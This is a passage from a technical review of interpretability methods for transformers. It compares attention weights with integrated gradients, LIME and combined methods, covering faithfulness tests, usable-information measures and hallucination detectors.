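In 2020, Bastings and Filippova argued for using gradients and other methods designed to measure the importance of inputs, instead of attention. But disagreement between attention and gradients doesn't show which one is wrong. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), Neely and colleagues concluded in 2021 that agreement between methods is not a valid test unless the right answer is known.

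### What attention leaves out of a one-layer model

Lopardo and colleagues compared the methods mathematically, using a model small enough to write out in full. It has one attention layer and classifies a text as positive or negative. The query comes from a special classification token. The layer averages the tokens' values using the attention weights, and a final linear layer turns the result into a score. With one head, the score is

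f = Σₜ aₜ (w · vₜ)

Here aₜ is the attention weight on token t, vₜ is the token's value, and w contains the weights of the final layer. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding is

∇ₜf = aₜ × [Wᵥᵀw + ((w · vₜ − f) / √d) × Wₖᵀq]

Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that turn an embedding into a value and a key, q is the query, and d is the number of entries in a key. The first term in the brackets is the embedding's effect on the token's value, and the second is its effect on the attention weights through the token's key.

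Both terms are multiplied by aₜ, which helps explain why gradients and attention correlate in this model. The rest of the formula can still change the ranking and the sign, as in this example with three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight aₜ | w · vₜ | Contribution aₜ(w · vₜ) | Effect of raising its attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | −0.72 |
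| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The contributions sum to the output, 0.4. Token A gets the most attention but contributes nothing, while token C gets the least and contributes the most. A contributes nothing because the final layer maps its value to zero. The last column is aₜ(w · vₜ − f), the slope of the output with respect to each token's score before the softmax. More attention to A would lower the output because it would take attention away from C.

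If the attention weights stayed fixed, the model would be linear, and IG with a baseline of zeros would give exactly the contributions in the table. But the weights change along the path, so IG's scores also include the effects of the keys and the query.

Lopardo and colleagues also studied LIME, which replaces random sets of words with an "unknown" token and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts in which no word repeats, they prove that a token's LIME score is approximately

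1.5 × [aₜ(w · vₜ) − a′ₜ(w · v′ₜ)]

where a′ₜ and v′ₜ are the attention weight and value of the unknown token in the same position. LIME therefore compares each word's contribution with that of its replacement, much as IG compares the input with a baseline. If the unknown token contributed 0.4 in C's position, C's score would be 1.5 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.9.

In one example with a sentiment classifier, the average and maximum attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods did. All the methods gave "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative.

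Lopardo and colleagues prove that attention weights omit the values and the final layer, both of which affect the output. They conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful information than attention weights. But their model has no feed-forward blocks or residual connections, and they warn that the link between gradients and attention may not hold in deeper networks. They derive formulas for the gradient, gradient × input and LIME, but not for IG. The formulas also don't show that any of these methods gives accurate scores for a large language model, which experiments would have to test.

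### How the experiments measure faithfulness

Most experiments remove tokens from the input and check whether removing those with high scores changes the output most, as in the comprehensiveness test described earlier. The sufficiency test measures how well the high-scoring tokens alone preserve the prediction. The deletion and insertion tests used for images also work for text.

As with images, removing parts of the input can produce something unlike the training data. Tests that remove a fixed share of tokens also ignore differences in score within that share. To use the full range of scores, Zhao and Shan proposed "soft" tests in 2024, which Huang and Chan describe as follows:

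1. Convert the scores to numbers between 0 and 1.
2. For sufficiency, keep each token with a probability equal to its score. For comprehensiveness, remove it with that probability. Set the embeddings of the removed tokens to zero.
3. Measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those for the full text.
4. Compare this change with the change from setting every embedding to zero.

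Suppose setting every embedding to zero moves the probabilities by 0.8. If keeping the important tokens leaves a change of 0.2, sufficiency is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If removing them causes a change of 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Higher scores are better on both measures.

Huang and Chan noticed that these tests favour methods whose scores are high on average, because those methods keep more text. In one experiment on film reviews, the sufficiency test kept an average of 17 words with attention scores, 18 with IG and 80 with random scores. Random scores got 0.132, against 0.089 for IG and 0.052 for attention, possibly just because the test kept more of each review.

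Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 average 0.36. With a target of 0.5, α is 1/2, and the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The correction makes the amount of text comparable, but the removed tokens still become zeros, which the model never saw in training. Scores also have to lie between 0 and 1, so IG gets no credit for correctly identifying a token that counts against the prediction. Two methods that rank the tokens identically can also get different results if one spreads its scores more evenly.

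### Results on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small models with public weights, on five datasets. Two contain film reviews, one contains yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and two require longer answers. The results changed considerably between an earlier version of the paper and the revised one:

| Version and model | Measure | IG | Attention | Random |
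|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised, Llama | Sufficiency | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.427 |
| Revised, Llama | Comprehensiveness | 0.864 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Earlier, Llama | Sufficiency | 0.331 | 0.278 | 0.379 |
| Earlier, Llama | Comprehensiveness | 0.872 | 0.430 | 1.078 |
| Earlier, Mistral | Sufficiency | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.333 |
| Earlier, Mistral | Comprehensiveness | 0.373 | 0.354 | 0.548 |

In the revised version, integrated gradients beat attention by 0.011 on sufficiency and 0.096 on comprehensiveness for Llama, while the two methods nearly tied for Mistral. The lead on comprehensiveness came from BoolQ. Attention did better on three of the other four datasets and had the higher average on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

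One dataset can dominate the average because comprehensiveness has no upper limit. The score exceeds 1 if removing some tokens changes the prediction more than setting every embedding to zero. In the earlier version, IG scored 1.434 on BoolQ with Llama but only 0.276 on short film reviews, so BoolQ contributed about five times as much to IG's average as the reviews did.

A more serious problem is that random scores beat both IG and attention on all four averages in the earlier version. Random scores contain no information about the model, so a test that ranks them highest can't show that either method is faithful. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies more evenly on the whole text, which would make random removal more damaging. That may be part of the reason, but random scores also did well with Llama. In the revised version, IG beats random scores on both measures for Llama, while attention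 beats them only on sufficiency.

Huang and Chan's comparison may understate how faithful both methods can be. They ran IG with 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, so the scores may contain large numerical errors. They took attention weights only from the last layer, where each position's vector already mixes information from many tokens.

Attention did better than IG on the ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which use only the order of the scores. Huang and Chan removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted sentiment flipped. Because they counted flips, a higher deletion score is better and a lower insertion score is better. The earlier version gives these averages for the two sets of film reviews:

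| Method | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.110 |
| IG | 0.242 | 0.143 | 0.258 | 0.140 |
| Random | 0.249 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.195 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.324 | 0.116 | 0.316 | 0.116 |

IG was slightly worse than random at finding words whose removal flips Llama's answer. But it was clearly better than random on the insertion test, so its scores contained some information about which words the answer depends on.

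Value Zeroing scores a token by blanking it out inside the model and measuring the effect. It did best on both Llama tests in this table, but had the lowest average sufficiency on the soft test. The two kinds of test appear to measure different properties, so "more faithful" has no clear meaning until the user chooses one. The second table is more relevant to someone who wants to find the few words that decide a label, and attention does better in that table.

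### High attention to evidence against the prediction

The main advantage of IG's scores is that they have a sign, which none of these tests measures. *Beyond Attention* (Nelson, 2026) illustrates this advantage with a transformer that takes gut bacteria as input instead of words. Each token represents one of 1,662 microbial species, and its embedding is the sum of a species vector and an abundance vector. Nelson trained the model to distinguish people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people, and it reached about 93% accuracy on validation data.

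Nelson applied IG to the logit for disease minus the logit for health. The baseline kept each species vector but replaced its abundance vector with the one for zero abundance. A positive score therefore means that the observed amount of a species, compared with none, moved the model's output toward a diagnosis of disease.

The two species with the most attention, *Staphylococcus epidermidis* and *Collinsella massiliensis*, both had negative average IG scores. A researcher who used attention to look for signs of disease would have picked two species that pushed the model's prediction toward health. Of the 15 species with the most attention, four were also among the 15 strongest indicators of health by IG score, and only one was among the strongest indicators of disease.

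Attention weights and IG scores also differ for absent species. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a species with zero abundance still gets some attention. Its IG score is exactly zero because its abundance matches the baseline, even if its absence is a sign of disease.

Nelson describes the study as a proof of concept and did not test the scores by removing species. Setting the abundance of *Staphylococcus epidermidis* to zero in real samples would show whether the model's prediction shifts toward disease, as the species' negative score suggests. Without such a test, the study shows that the two methods disagree, but it relies on IG for the direction of each species' effect on the prediction.

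### Combining attention with gradients

Attention weights alone don't measure their effect on the output, so several methods multiply them by gradients. Grad-SAM, which Barkan and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, replaces negative gradients with zero, and averages the results over all layers and heads. Self-attention attribution, the method by Hao and colleagues described earlier, multiplies each weight by the average gradient along a path instead of the gradient at the actual weights.

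Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, tested such combinations on BERT. One of their methods uses only the attention from the classification token, whose vector determines the prediction. They derive it from Shapley values, but each token's effect in this version is independent of the others, so the calculation reduces to multiplying weights by positive gradients and averaging. They measured comprehensiveness by masking up to half of the tokens:

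| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights, summed | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention from the classification token × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |

Choosing the right attention weights almost doubled comprehensiveness on the short reviews and nearly tripled it on the other two datasets. On long reviews and news, these weights, which use no gradients, did about as well as Grad-SAM. A comparison that finds attention unfaithful may therefore have used a poor summary of the attention weights.

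Multiplying the same weights by their gradients raised comprehensiveness by a further 66% to 77% and improved sufficiency on all three datasets. The combined scores were close to those of SHAP, or better, and took one forward and one backward pass instead of the many runs that SHAP needs. This is good evidence that gradients contain information about a token's importance that attention lacks. It is less clear whether attention contains information that gradients lack, because Eggen and colleagues tested neither gradients alone nor IG.

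Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines the two differently. At each layer, it scores token i as

Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ × (g · vᵢ))

Here λᵢ measures attention, vᵢ is the token's value, and g is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the attention layer's output. This is the contribution from the one-layer model, with the gradient in place of the final layer's weights. In the three-token example, Grad-ELLM would give scores of 0, 0 and 1 if λᵢ were the ordinary attention weight. It would correctly rank C first but score B the same as A, because ReLU removes negative contributions.

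By default, Grad-ELLM also replaces softmax with a linear scaling that sets the highest attention score to 1 and the lowest to 0. For scores of 10, 8 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00, while the linear scaling gives 1, 0.8 and 0. Grad-ELLM's scores are therefore spread over more tokens.

In the earlier version of the experiment, Grad-ELLM had the highest average sufficiency on both models, at 0.401 for Llama and 0.383 for Mistral. But random scores reached 0.379 and 0.333, and they beat Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness for Mistral. Raw attention beat the default version of Grad-ELLM on the deletion and insertion tests for both models. So part of the gain on the soft tests seems to come from spreading the scores more evenly rather than ranking the tokens better. Eggen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for combining attention with gradients, because they compare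 the same attention weights with and without gradients and use a test that depends only on the ranking.

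## What would show that attribution features add information beyond attention?

IG features add information beyond attention if adding them to a second model that already has attention features improves its predictions, for example of whether the language model's answer is wrong. The IG scores don't have to be faithful to improve these predictions, as the filler tokens in Bai and colleagues' experiment showed.

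### From scores to predictions

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the language model on many examples and label each one, for instance by whether the answer was correct.
2. Record the attention weights and compute IG scores for a chosen output.
3. Summarise the scores as a list of features.
4. Train a second model on some of the examples to predict the label from the features. This is often a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with learned weights and turns the total into a probability.
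5. Measure the second model's AUROC on examples it did not see in training.

Texts differ in length, but a logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every text, so analysts often reduce the token scores to a few summary features. One is the share of the total that goes to the highest-scoring tokens. Another is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.36 bits, while four equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits.

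Attention weights are already shares, but an analyst has to convert IG scores into shares by taking their absolute values and dividing each by the total. This discards the signs and the overall size, so scores of 3 and −1 give the same features as scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The signs are one of the main things IG might add to attention, and the analyst could keep them by totaling the positive and negative scores separately.

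Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, expected attributions to concentrate on a few tokens, such as "Germany" in a question about its capital, when a model answers correctly, and to spread out when it doesn't. They examined the entropy of IG scores and also trained a recurrent network on the full list of token scores, because it accepts lists of any length. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, instead trained a logistic regression on summaries of attention, such as the average and maximum entropy of the attention weights as a model solves a mathematics problem, and the variation in entropy between layers.

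### Three claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim about IG features | Comparison |
|---|---|
| They beat chance | AUROC with IG features and 0.5 |
| They beat attention features | AUROC with IG features and AUROC with attention features |
| They add to attention features | AUROC with both and AUROC with attention features |

IG features add information only if combining them with attention features improves prediction over attention features alone. They can do this even if they predict no better than chance on their own, and beating chance doesn't guarantee that they do. The following toy cases show why. Each has one attention feature and one IG feature, both either 0 or 1, and a label that is 1 in half of the examples.

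| IG feature | AUROC, attention alone | AUROC, IG alone | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is the exclusive-or of the two features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Copy of the attention feature | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| As accurate as attention, with independent errors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Less accurate than attention, with independent errors | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

In the exclusive-or case, the label is 1 when exactly one feature is 1. Either feature alone is useless because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but together they determine the label. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, use a version of this example to warn against discarding variables that look useless by themselves. The copy of the attention feature, by contrast, predicts well alone but adds nothing to a model that already has the original.

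Guyon and Elisseeff also show that highly correlated variables can complement each other. Suppose the IG feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the attention feature is the same noise plus 1 for positive examples and minus 1 for negative ones. The two features correlate at 0.995. Alone, IG has an AUROC of 0.5 and attention has one of about 0.56, but subtracting IG from attention gives the label exactly. The correlations between attention and gradients that Jain and Wallace measured therefore can't show whether gradients add information.

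Real features can also overlap almost completely. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) tested whether attention features help detect answers that a given text does not support when the detector already has the language model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes at each layer. In one of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, the AUROC was 0.866 with attention features, 0.864 with hidden states and 0.866 with both.

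Researchers sometimes report detailed statistics for a comparison that does not test whether a feature adds information. More and Pawar give confidence intervals for how much attention features outperform the model's output confidence. They show the combination of the two only as a curve in a plot, although the combination is needed to test whether attention adds anything to output confidence.

### Why "information" needs a definition

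In Claude Shannon's information theory, the mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It assumes unlimited ability to work out the connection. The data processing inequality says that no calculation on X can increase it:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Once an analyst has chosen the model, the baseline and the target, the IG scores depend only on the prompt and the model's answer, so they can't contain any information about the label that this text lacks.

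IG would probably add no information to a complete set of attention weights either. Two different texts almost never produce exactly the same weights, so someone with unlimited computing power could identify the text from its weights, run the model and compute the IG scores. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about language models' internal vectors. A unique number for each sentence preserves as much mutual information as the vectors do, but is far less useful.

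In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure only the information that a limited set of models can use. In their example, encrypted messages have the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but anyone trying to predict the plans would prefer the decrypted text.

Let V be the set of models that an analyst allows, such as all logistic regressions. Each model f assigns a probability to every possible label. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X is the lowest average surprise that any model in V can achieve:

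Hᵥ(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with predicting without X:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information. For a suitable set of linear models, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) explains that a feature doesn't create new information but can make existing information more usable. IG could do this by summarising how a network of billions of parameters responds to each token, which a logistic regression could not work out from the text.

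The answer then depends on V. In the exclusive-or example, a logistic regression with both features stays at an AUROC of 0.5, because no weighted sum of them separates the two labels. If it also receives their product, it can compute the label exactly as a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the features. IG therefore adds 0 bits for the model without the product and 1 bit for the model with it. A large network might also get information from the attention weights that a logistic regression could get only from IG.

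### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues extend usable information to measure what new information adds to features a model already has. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal values. Researchers usually train one probe on the values of interest and another on baseline features, then compare their performance. Their method, conditional probing, gives the baseline features to both probes and the values of interest to only one.

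Here, B stands for the attention features and φ(X) for the IG features:

Iᵥ(φ(X) → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, φ(X))

To estimate how much information the IG features add, an analyst trains one probe on the attention features, with zeros in place of the IG features, and another on both sets, then subtracts the second probe's average log loss on held-out data from the first's. In the toy cases, the attention feature with an AUROC of 0.8 leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. Adding an equally accurate IG feature with independent errors reduces this to 0.54 bits, so the IG feature adds 0.18 bits. An IG feature that copies the attention feature adds 0 bits. The usual method compares a probe trained only on attention with one trained only on IG, and it finds no difference in either case.

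The choice of test also affects results on real networks. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much probes could learn about a word's part of speech from the two upper layers of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Compared with a probe on the word's initial embedding, a probe on the first of these layers scored 0.20 bits higher and a probe on the second scored 0.16 bits higher. When the layer probes also received the embedding, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Half of the apparent decline from the first layer to the second therefore came from losing information that the embedding already contained.

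In theory, added information is never negative, because the best model in V can ignore the new features, but the second model can still overfit them and do worse on new data. If adding IG features lowers the AUROC, training has failed to find the best model, and IG may still contain usable information.

Estimates can fall slightly above or below zero even when the true value is zero, so Zhang and colleagues count a feature as useful only if its estimate is at least 0.01 bits. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, they found 0.649 bits of usable information in the full text and 0.563 in the offensive words alone. The rest of the text adds 0.086 bits, which passes a threshold of 0.01 but not one of 0.1, so the choice of threshold can decide the result. More data makes small gains easier to detect, but for linear models, the error bound that Xu and colleagues derive halves only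 when the number of examples quadruples.

### Equal classifiers and comparable features

A fair test trains the same kind of classifier, tuned the same way, on every set of features. Snyder and colleagues trained a four-layer recurrent network on IG scores and a network with one hidden layer on attention weights, so a difference in results could come from the classifiers as well as the features. They tried larger versions of both networks without improvement, but did not train the same kind of network on each set of features.

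The number of features also matters, because a larger set can contain more information but makes it easier for the second model to overfit. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) used 10 attribution values per word, but took its attention features from every layer, head and position, which gives 12 × 12 × 11 = 1,584 values for GPT-2 small. Volodichev and colleagues compressed their hidden states and their largest set of attention features to 64 numbers each.

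A model with both attention and IG features has twice as many inputs as a model with only one set. An analyst can control for this by shuffling the IG features between examples. This keeps the number of inputs the same, but the shuffled features no longer correspond to the labels, so any real gain from adding them should disappear.

IG can also appear to add information because the attention features it is compared with are poor. IG scores reflect every layer, while Snyder and colleagues used only the last layer's attention from the final token of the question. If IG improved on those features, attention from earlier layers might do the same with less computation. A convincing test would start with the best attention features available and take both kinds of score from the same tokens.

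### Choosing what IG explains

Snyder and colleagues computed IG for the first token of each answer, which was a line break in 96% of cases. Their scores therefore mostly explain why the model started a new line. This puts IG at a disadvantage to attention weights, which don't depend on which output the analyst chooses to explain. A better target would be the first token of the answer's text, such as "Berlin".

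In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used 120 questions to test how much such choices matter. The model, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many alternative blocks. Explaining a token's logit, its probability or its log-probability gave noticeably different rankings of the prompt tokens, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

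IG scores also depend on which tokens can receive credit. When Nguyen applied IG to the whole text, 29% of the total absolute score went to tokens that the model had generated earlier in its answer, and 25% went to the question. Holding the generated tokens fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.63. Features based only on the question can therefore differ from features based on the whole text, even for the same prediction.

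Numerical error could hide a real gain from adding attribution features. The median gap between the sum of Nguyen's scores and the true change in the logit was 121% of that change at 50 steps, the setting that Snyder and colleagues used on other models, and 47% at 200 steps. Much of the error arose because the model's choice of experts changed along the path. Keeping that choice fixed reduced the gap to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. The rankings still usually did better than random ones on deletion and insertion tests, so features based on rank may be more reliable than features based on the size of the scores.

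### Shortcuts and chance results

The second model may use the scores to detect something simpler, such as the length of the text. For example, the entropy of evenly spread scores rises from 3 bits for 8 tokens to 6 bits for 64. In HaluEval, a collection of correct and false answers, Volodichev and colleagues found that the number of words in an answer predicts whether it is false with an AUROC of 0.970. When they removed answers until the correct and false ones had the same distribution of lengths, the AUROC fell to 0.500. Another solution is to include length among the baseline features, so that the comparison measures only what IG adds to length and attention together.

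Repeated splits show whether a gain depends on which examples are in the test set. Snyder and colleagues used a single split, with 80% of the examples for training. Only 6% of Falcon-40B's answers about birthplaces were correct, so the test set of 2,000 had about 120 correct answers. That few correct answers gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.025, so a small gain could easily be due to chance.

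More and Pawar divided their data into five parts, tested on each in turn, and repeated this ten times with new divisions. The 50 resulting measurements aren't independent because the training sets overlap, so an ordinary significance test makes the results look more certain than they are.

Volodichev and colleagues resampled the test set 100,000 times and compared detectors on the same examples each time. They kept near-duplicate texts on the same side of the train-test split so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a text from training. They also corrected for making 12 comparisons, since 12 independent tests at the 5% level would otherwise have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. But their method does not retrain the detectors, so it misses differences between training runs.

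Researchers should also choose the measure of success in advance. In the example where adding attention to hidden states raised the AUROC by only 0.002, it raised F1 from 0.557 to 0.601, although the F1 gain was not statistically significant. The two measures can differ because F1 depends on the threshold for calling an answer false, while AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked.

### What the extra features cost

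A language model computes attention weights as it runs, but fast software doesn't always keep them. FlashAttention, a widely used method, processes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. For one layer with 32 heads, that table would take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens. Volodichev and colleagues modified FlashAttention to save summary statistics during the computation. With this change, a forward pass on Qwen3-8B took 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000.

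IG's scores could add usable information and still not be worth computing, because IG needs many extra passes through the model and the same computation could produce other features. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, and according to More and Pawar it requires 5 to 10 generated answers per question. For someone building a detector, IG would have to improve on attention by more than such alternatives do with a similar amount of computation.

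## Do the features help detect hallucinations?

Integrated gradients (IG) features have helped to detect hallucinations in translation, but they did much worse than attention features in the closest direct comparison. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its source text. A detector is a second model that tries to recognise hallucinations, here using numbers from inside the language model. None of the studies below compares a detector that uses both attention and IG with one that uses attention alone, so they give only indirect evidence on whether IG adds information to attention.

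### The closest direct test

Snyder and colleagues asked six open models short factual questions and trained separate detectors on four kinds of feature. The models were two sizes each of OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon, with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters. Some questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia such as "Who won Super Bowl XX?". The others came from T-REx, a database of facts, and asked for capitals, founders and places of birth. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. When the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, this rule matched their labels for 98 of them.

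All the features describe the model just before it writes the first token of its answer. They are the IG scores of the question's tokens, the softmax probabilities of the possible first tokens, the last layer's attention weights, and the activations of that layer's fully connected block. Averaged over the six models, the detectors had these AUROCs:

| Questions | IG | Softmax | Attention | Activations |
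|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Capitals | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Founders | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Places of birth | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Attention did better than IG in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, while IG's ranged from 0.34 to 0.68 and was below 0.5 in 15 cases. The gap was smallest for OPT-30B on capitals, where attention scored 0.72 and IG 0.68.

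IG and attention differ much less in accuracy, the share of answers that a detector labels correctly. IG averages 72% and attention 74%, but always choosing the more common label would give 71%. Most of the models' answers were wrong, so a detector can be accurate without telling right answers from wrong ones, a problem that AUROC does not have.

For the three larger models, Snyder and colleagues also trained a detector on all four kinds of feature together. Its AUROC averaged 0.62 over the four datasets and a mixture of them. On the same tests, detectors trained on a single kind of feature averaged 0.72 for attention, 0.74 for activations and 0.65 for softmax probabilities. The combined detector beat the best of the single-feature detectors in only one of 15 cases.

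This is the only test in the study that puts IG and attention in the same detector, but it provides little evidence about either. The combined detector could have learned to ignore its extra inputs, so its lower score shows only that training did not find the best network. Snyder and colleagues suggest the score was lower because the detector had far more inputs and mixed recurrent layers with ordinary ones. Even if it had done better than attention alone, the gain could have come from the softmax probabilities or the activations, which were also inputs.

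### Why did IG do so badly?

Using IG to explain the first token of each answer probably hurt its results most. That token was nearly always a line break, though 18% of Falcon's answers about places of birth began with "where". A model writes the line break whether or not it can correctly name a company's founder.

This choice harms the other features less. By the time the model generates the line break, it has processed the whole question, and its internal vectors at that position contain thousands of numbers that can influence the rest of the answer. IG explains only a single output, but a detector can use those numbers even though the next token is uninformative.

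Snyder and colleagues tried features from the last token, and from all the generated tokens combined, without a meaningful improvement. This is some evidence that the line break wasn't the problem. But they describe these experiments as preliminary and give no separate results for IG. The last of up to 100 generated tokens may also be as irrelevant to the fact in question as the first.

They also used a baseline of zeros and reduced each token's scores to an L2 norm, which loses completeness, even though completeness was one of their reasons for choosing IG. *Jacobian Scopes* tested the same combination on language models and found that the scores were concentrated on the earliest tokens and decayed roughly exponentially along the text. If the same happened here, the scores would have depended more on a token's position than on its relevance to the answer.

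The detectors also differed, since only the IG scores went to a recurrent network. Enlarging that network from 4 layers to 12 lowered its AUROC for Falcon-40B on TriviaQA from 0.48 to 0.46, so the network's size was not the problem. Snyder and colleagues did not try training a simple classifier on a few summaries of the IG scores, which would have needed less training data.

Some of the results are too far below chance for useless features to explain. On capitals, the IG detector for OPT-6.7B had an AUROC of 0.34. With 2,000 test questions, a detector that had learned nothing would usually score within 0.03 of 0.5. Reversing this detector's ranking would give 0.66. A pattern is unlikely to reverse between the training and test questions when the split is random.

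The result for OpenLLaMA-7B on capitals is even stranger. The IG detector labelled 70% of the answers correctly, compared with about 56% for always choosing the more common label, but its AUROC was 0.35. Both numbers can be correct only if the detector ranked the answers on each side of its threshold almost perfectly backwards. A mistake in training or scoring seems at least as likely. The TriviaQA results, where IG was slightly better than chance, are easier to believe.

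The results also gave little support to the idea that attributions spread out when a model hallucinates, although one pair of questions fits it. Falcon-40B correctly answered "The resort town of Sliema is on which Mediterranean Island?", with the highest scores on "town" and "island". When it named the wrong Scottish hero in answer to another question, the scores were spread out. Over whole datasets, the entropy of the scores, a measure of their spread, was slightly higher for wrong answers on TriviaQA but slightly lower for wrong answers on the three T-REx topics. Treating high entropy as a sign of hallucination would therefore be misleading on three of the four datasets.

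Like IG, SelfCheckGPT performed poorly on these questions. It generates several answers and checks whether they agree, and its AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.58. But Snyder and colleagues generated its 20 answers at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers more alike. They also tried a higher temperature with one model, and it did not improve the results.

IG scores are a poor basis for a detector when they are computed for a line break, from a baseline of zeros, and reduced to norms. They are also the only one of the four kinds of feature that needs extra passes through the model. The success of attention and activations is more secure, because it holds for all six models and appears before they generate any text. The IG result covers only one way of computing the scores. Whether IG scores for the answer itself would do better, or would improve a detector that already uses attention,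 remains untested.

### A clearer signal in translation

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) had more success with a Romanian–English translation model. Human raters had scored its translations from 0 to 100. Tang and colleagues treated the 567 sentences scored below 25 as hallucinated and the 3,134 scored above 85 as correct. Some hallucinations repeat a fragment such as "B6" over and over, and others are fluent sentences unrelated to the original.

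For each token of a translation, they computed IG scores for the source tokens and for the tokens that the model had already written. The baseline replaced the source sentence with padding and kept only the marker that starts the translation. They summed each token's scores over its embedding dimensions, so they avoided both the zero baseline and the norm. Wrong translations had higher average entropy:

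| Entropy of IG scores over | Correct (standard deviation) | Hallucinated (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Source tokens | 3.51 (0.52) | 3.91 (0.50) |
| Tokens already written | 1.73 (0.99) | 2.47 (1.15) |

If the values in each group follow a bell curve, the source entropy alone would have an AUROC of about 0.71, and the entropy over tokens already written about 0.69. Both are well above IG's average in the test by Snyder and colleagues. But some of the difference may come from sentence length, because longer sentences have more tokens to spread the scores over and Tang and colleagues did not adjust for length.

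They then trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to label single tokens as hallucinated or not, using the two entropies and two measures of how the scores change from token to token. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.61. Calling every token hallucinated would give about 0.27 if the test data had the same mix as the full dataset and the two kinds of sentence were equally long. The labels are rough because every token in a bad translation counts as hallucinated, including words like "the".

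IG is better suited to detecting hallucinations in translations than in answers to factual questions. A correct translation has to come from the source sentence, so weak or scattered credit on the source is a warning sign. The answer to "Who founded Amazon?" comes from what the model learned in training, but IG divides credit only among the inputs. The scores on the question's tokens can show which fact the model tried to retrieve, but not whether it had ever learned that fact.

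Tang and colleagues also continued training the model with a penalty on high source entropy, and compared the result with a copy trained further without the penalty. To score the output without reference translations, they used Google Translate to translate the English back into Romanian and measured its overlap with the original sentence using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. BLEU rose from 10.7 to 24.5 on the sentences that had triggered hallucinations and from 35.3 to 44.9 on those that the model had translated well.

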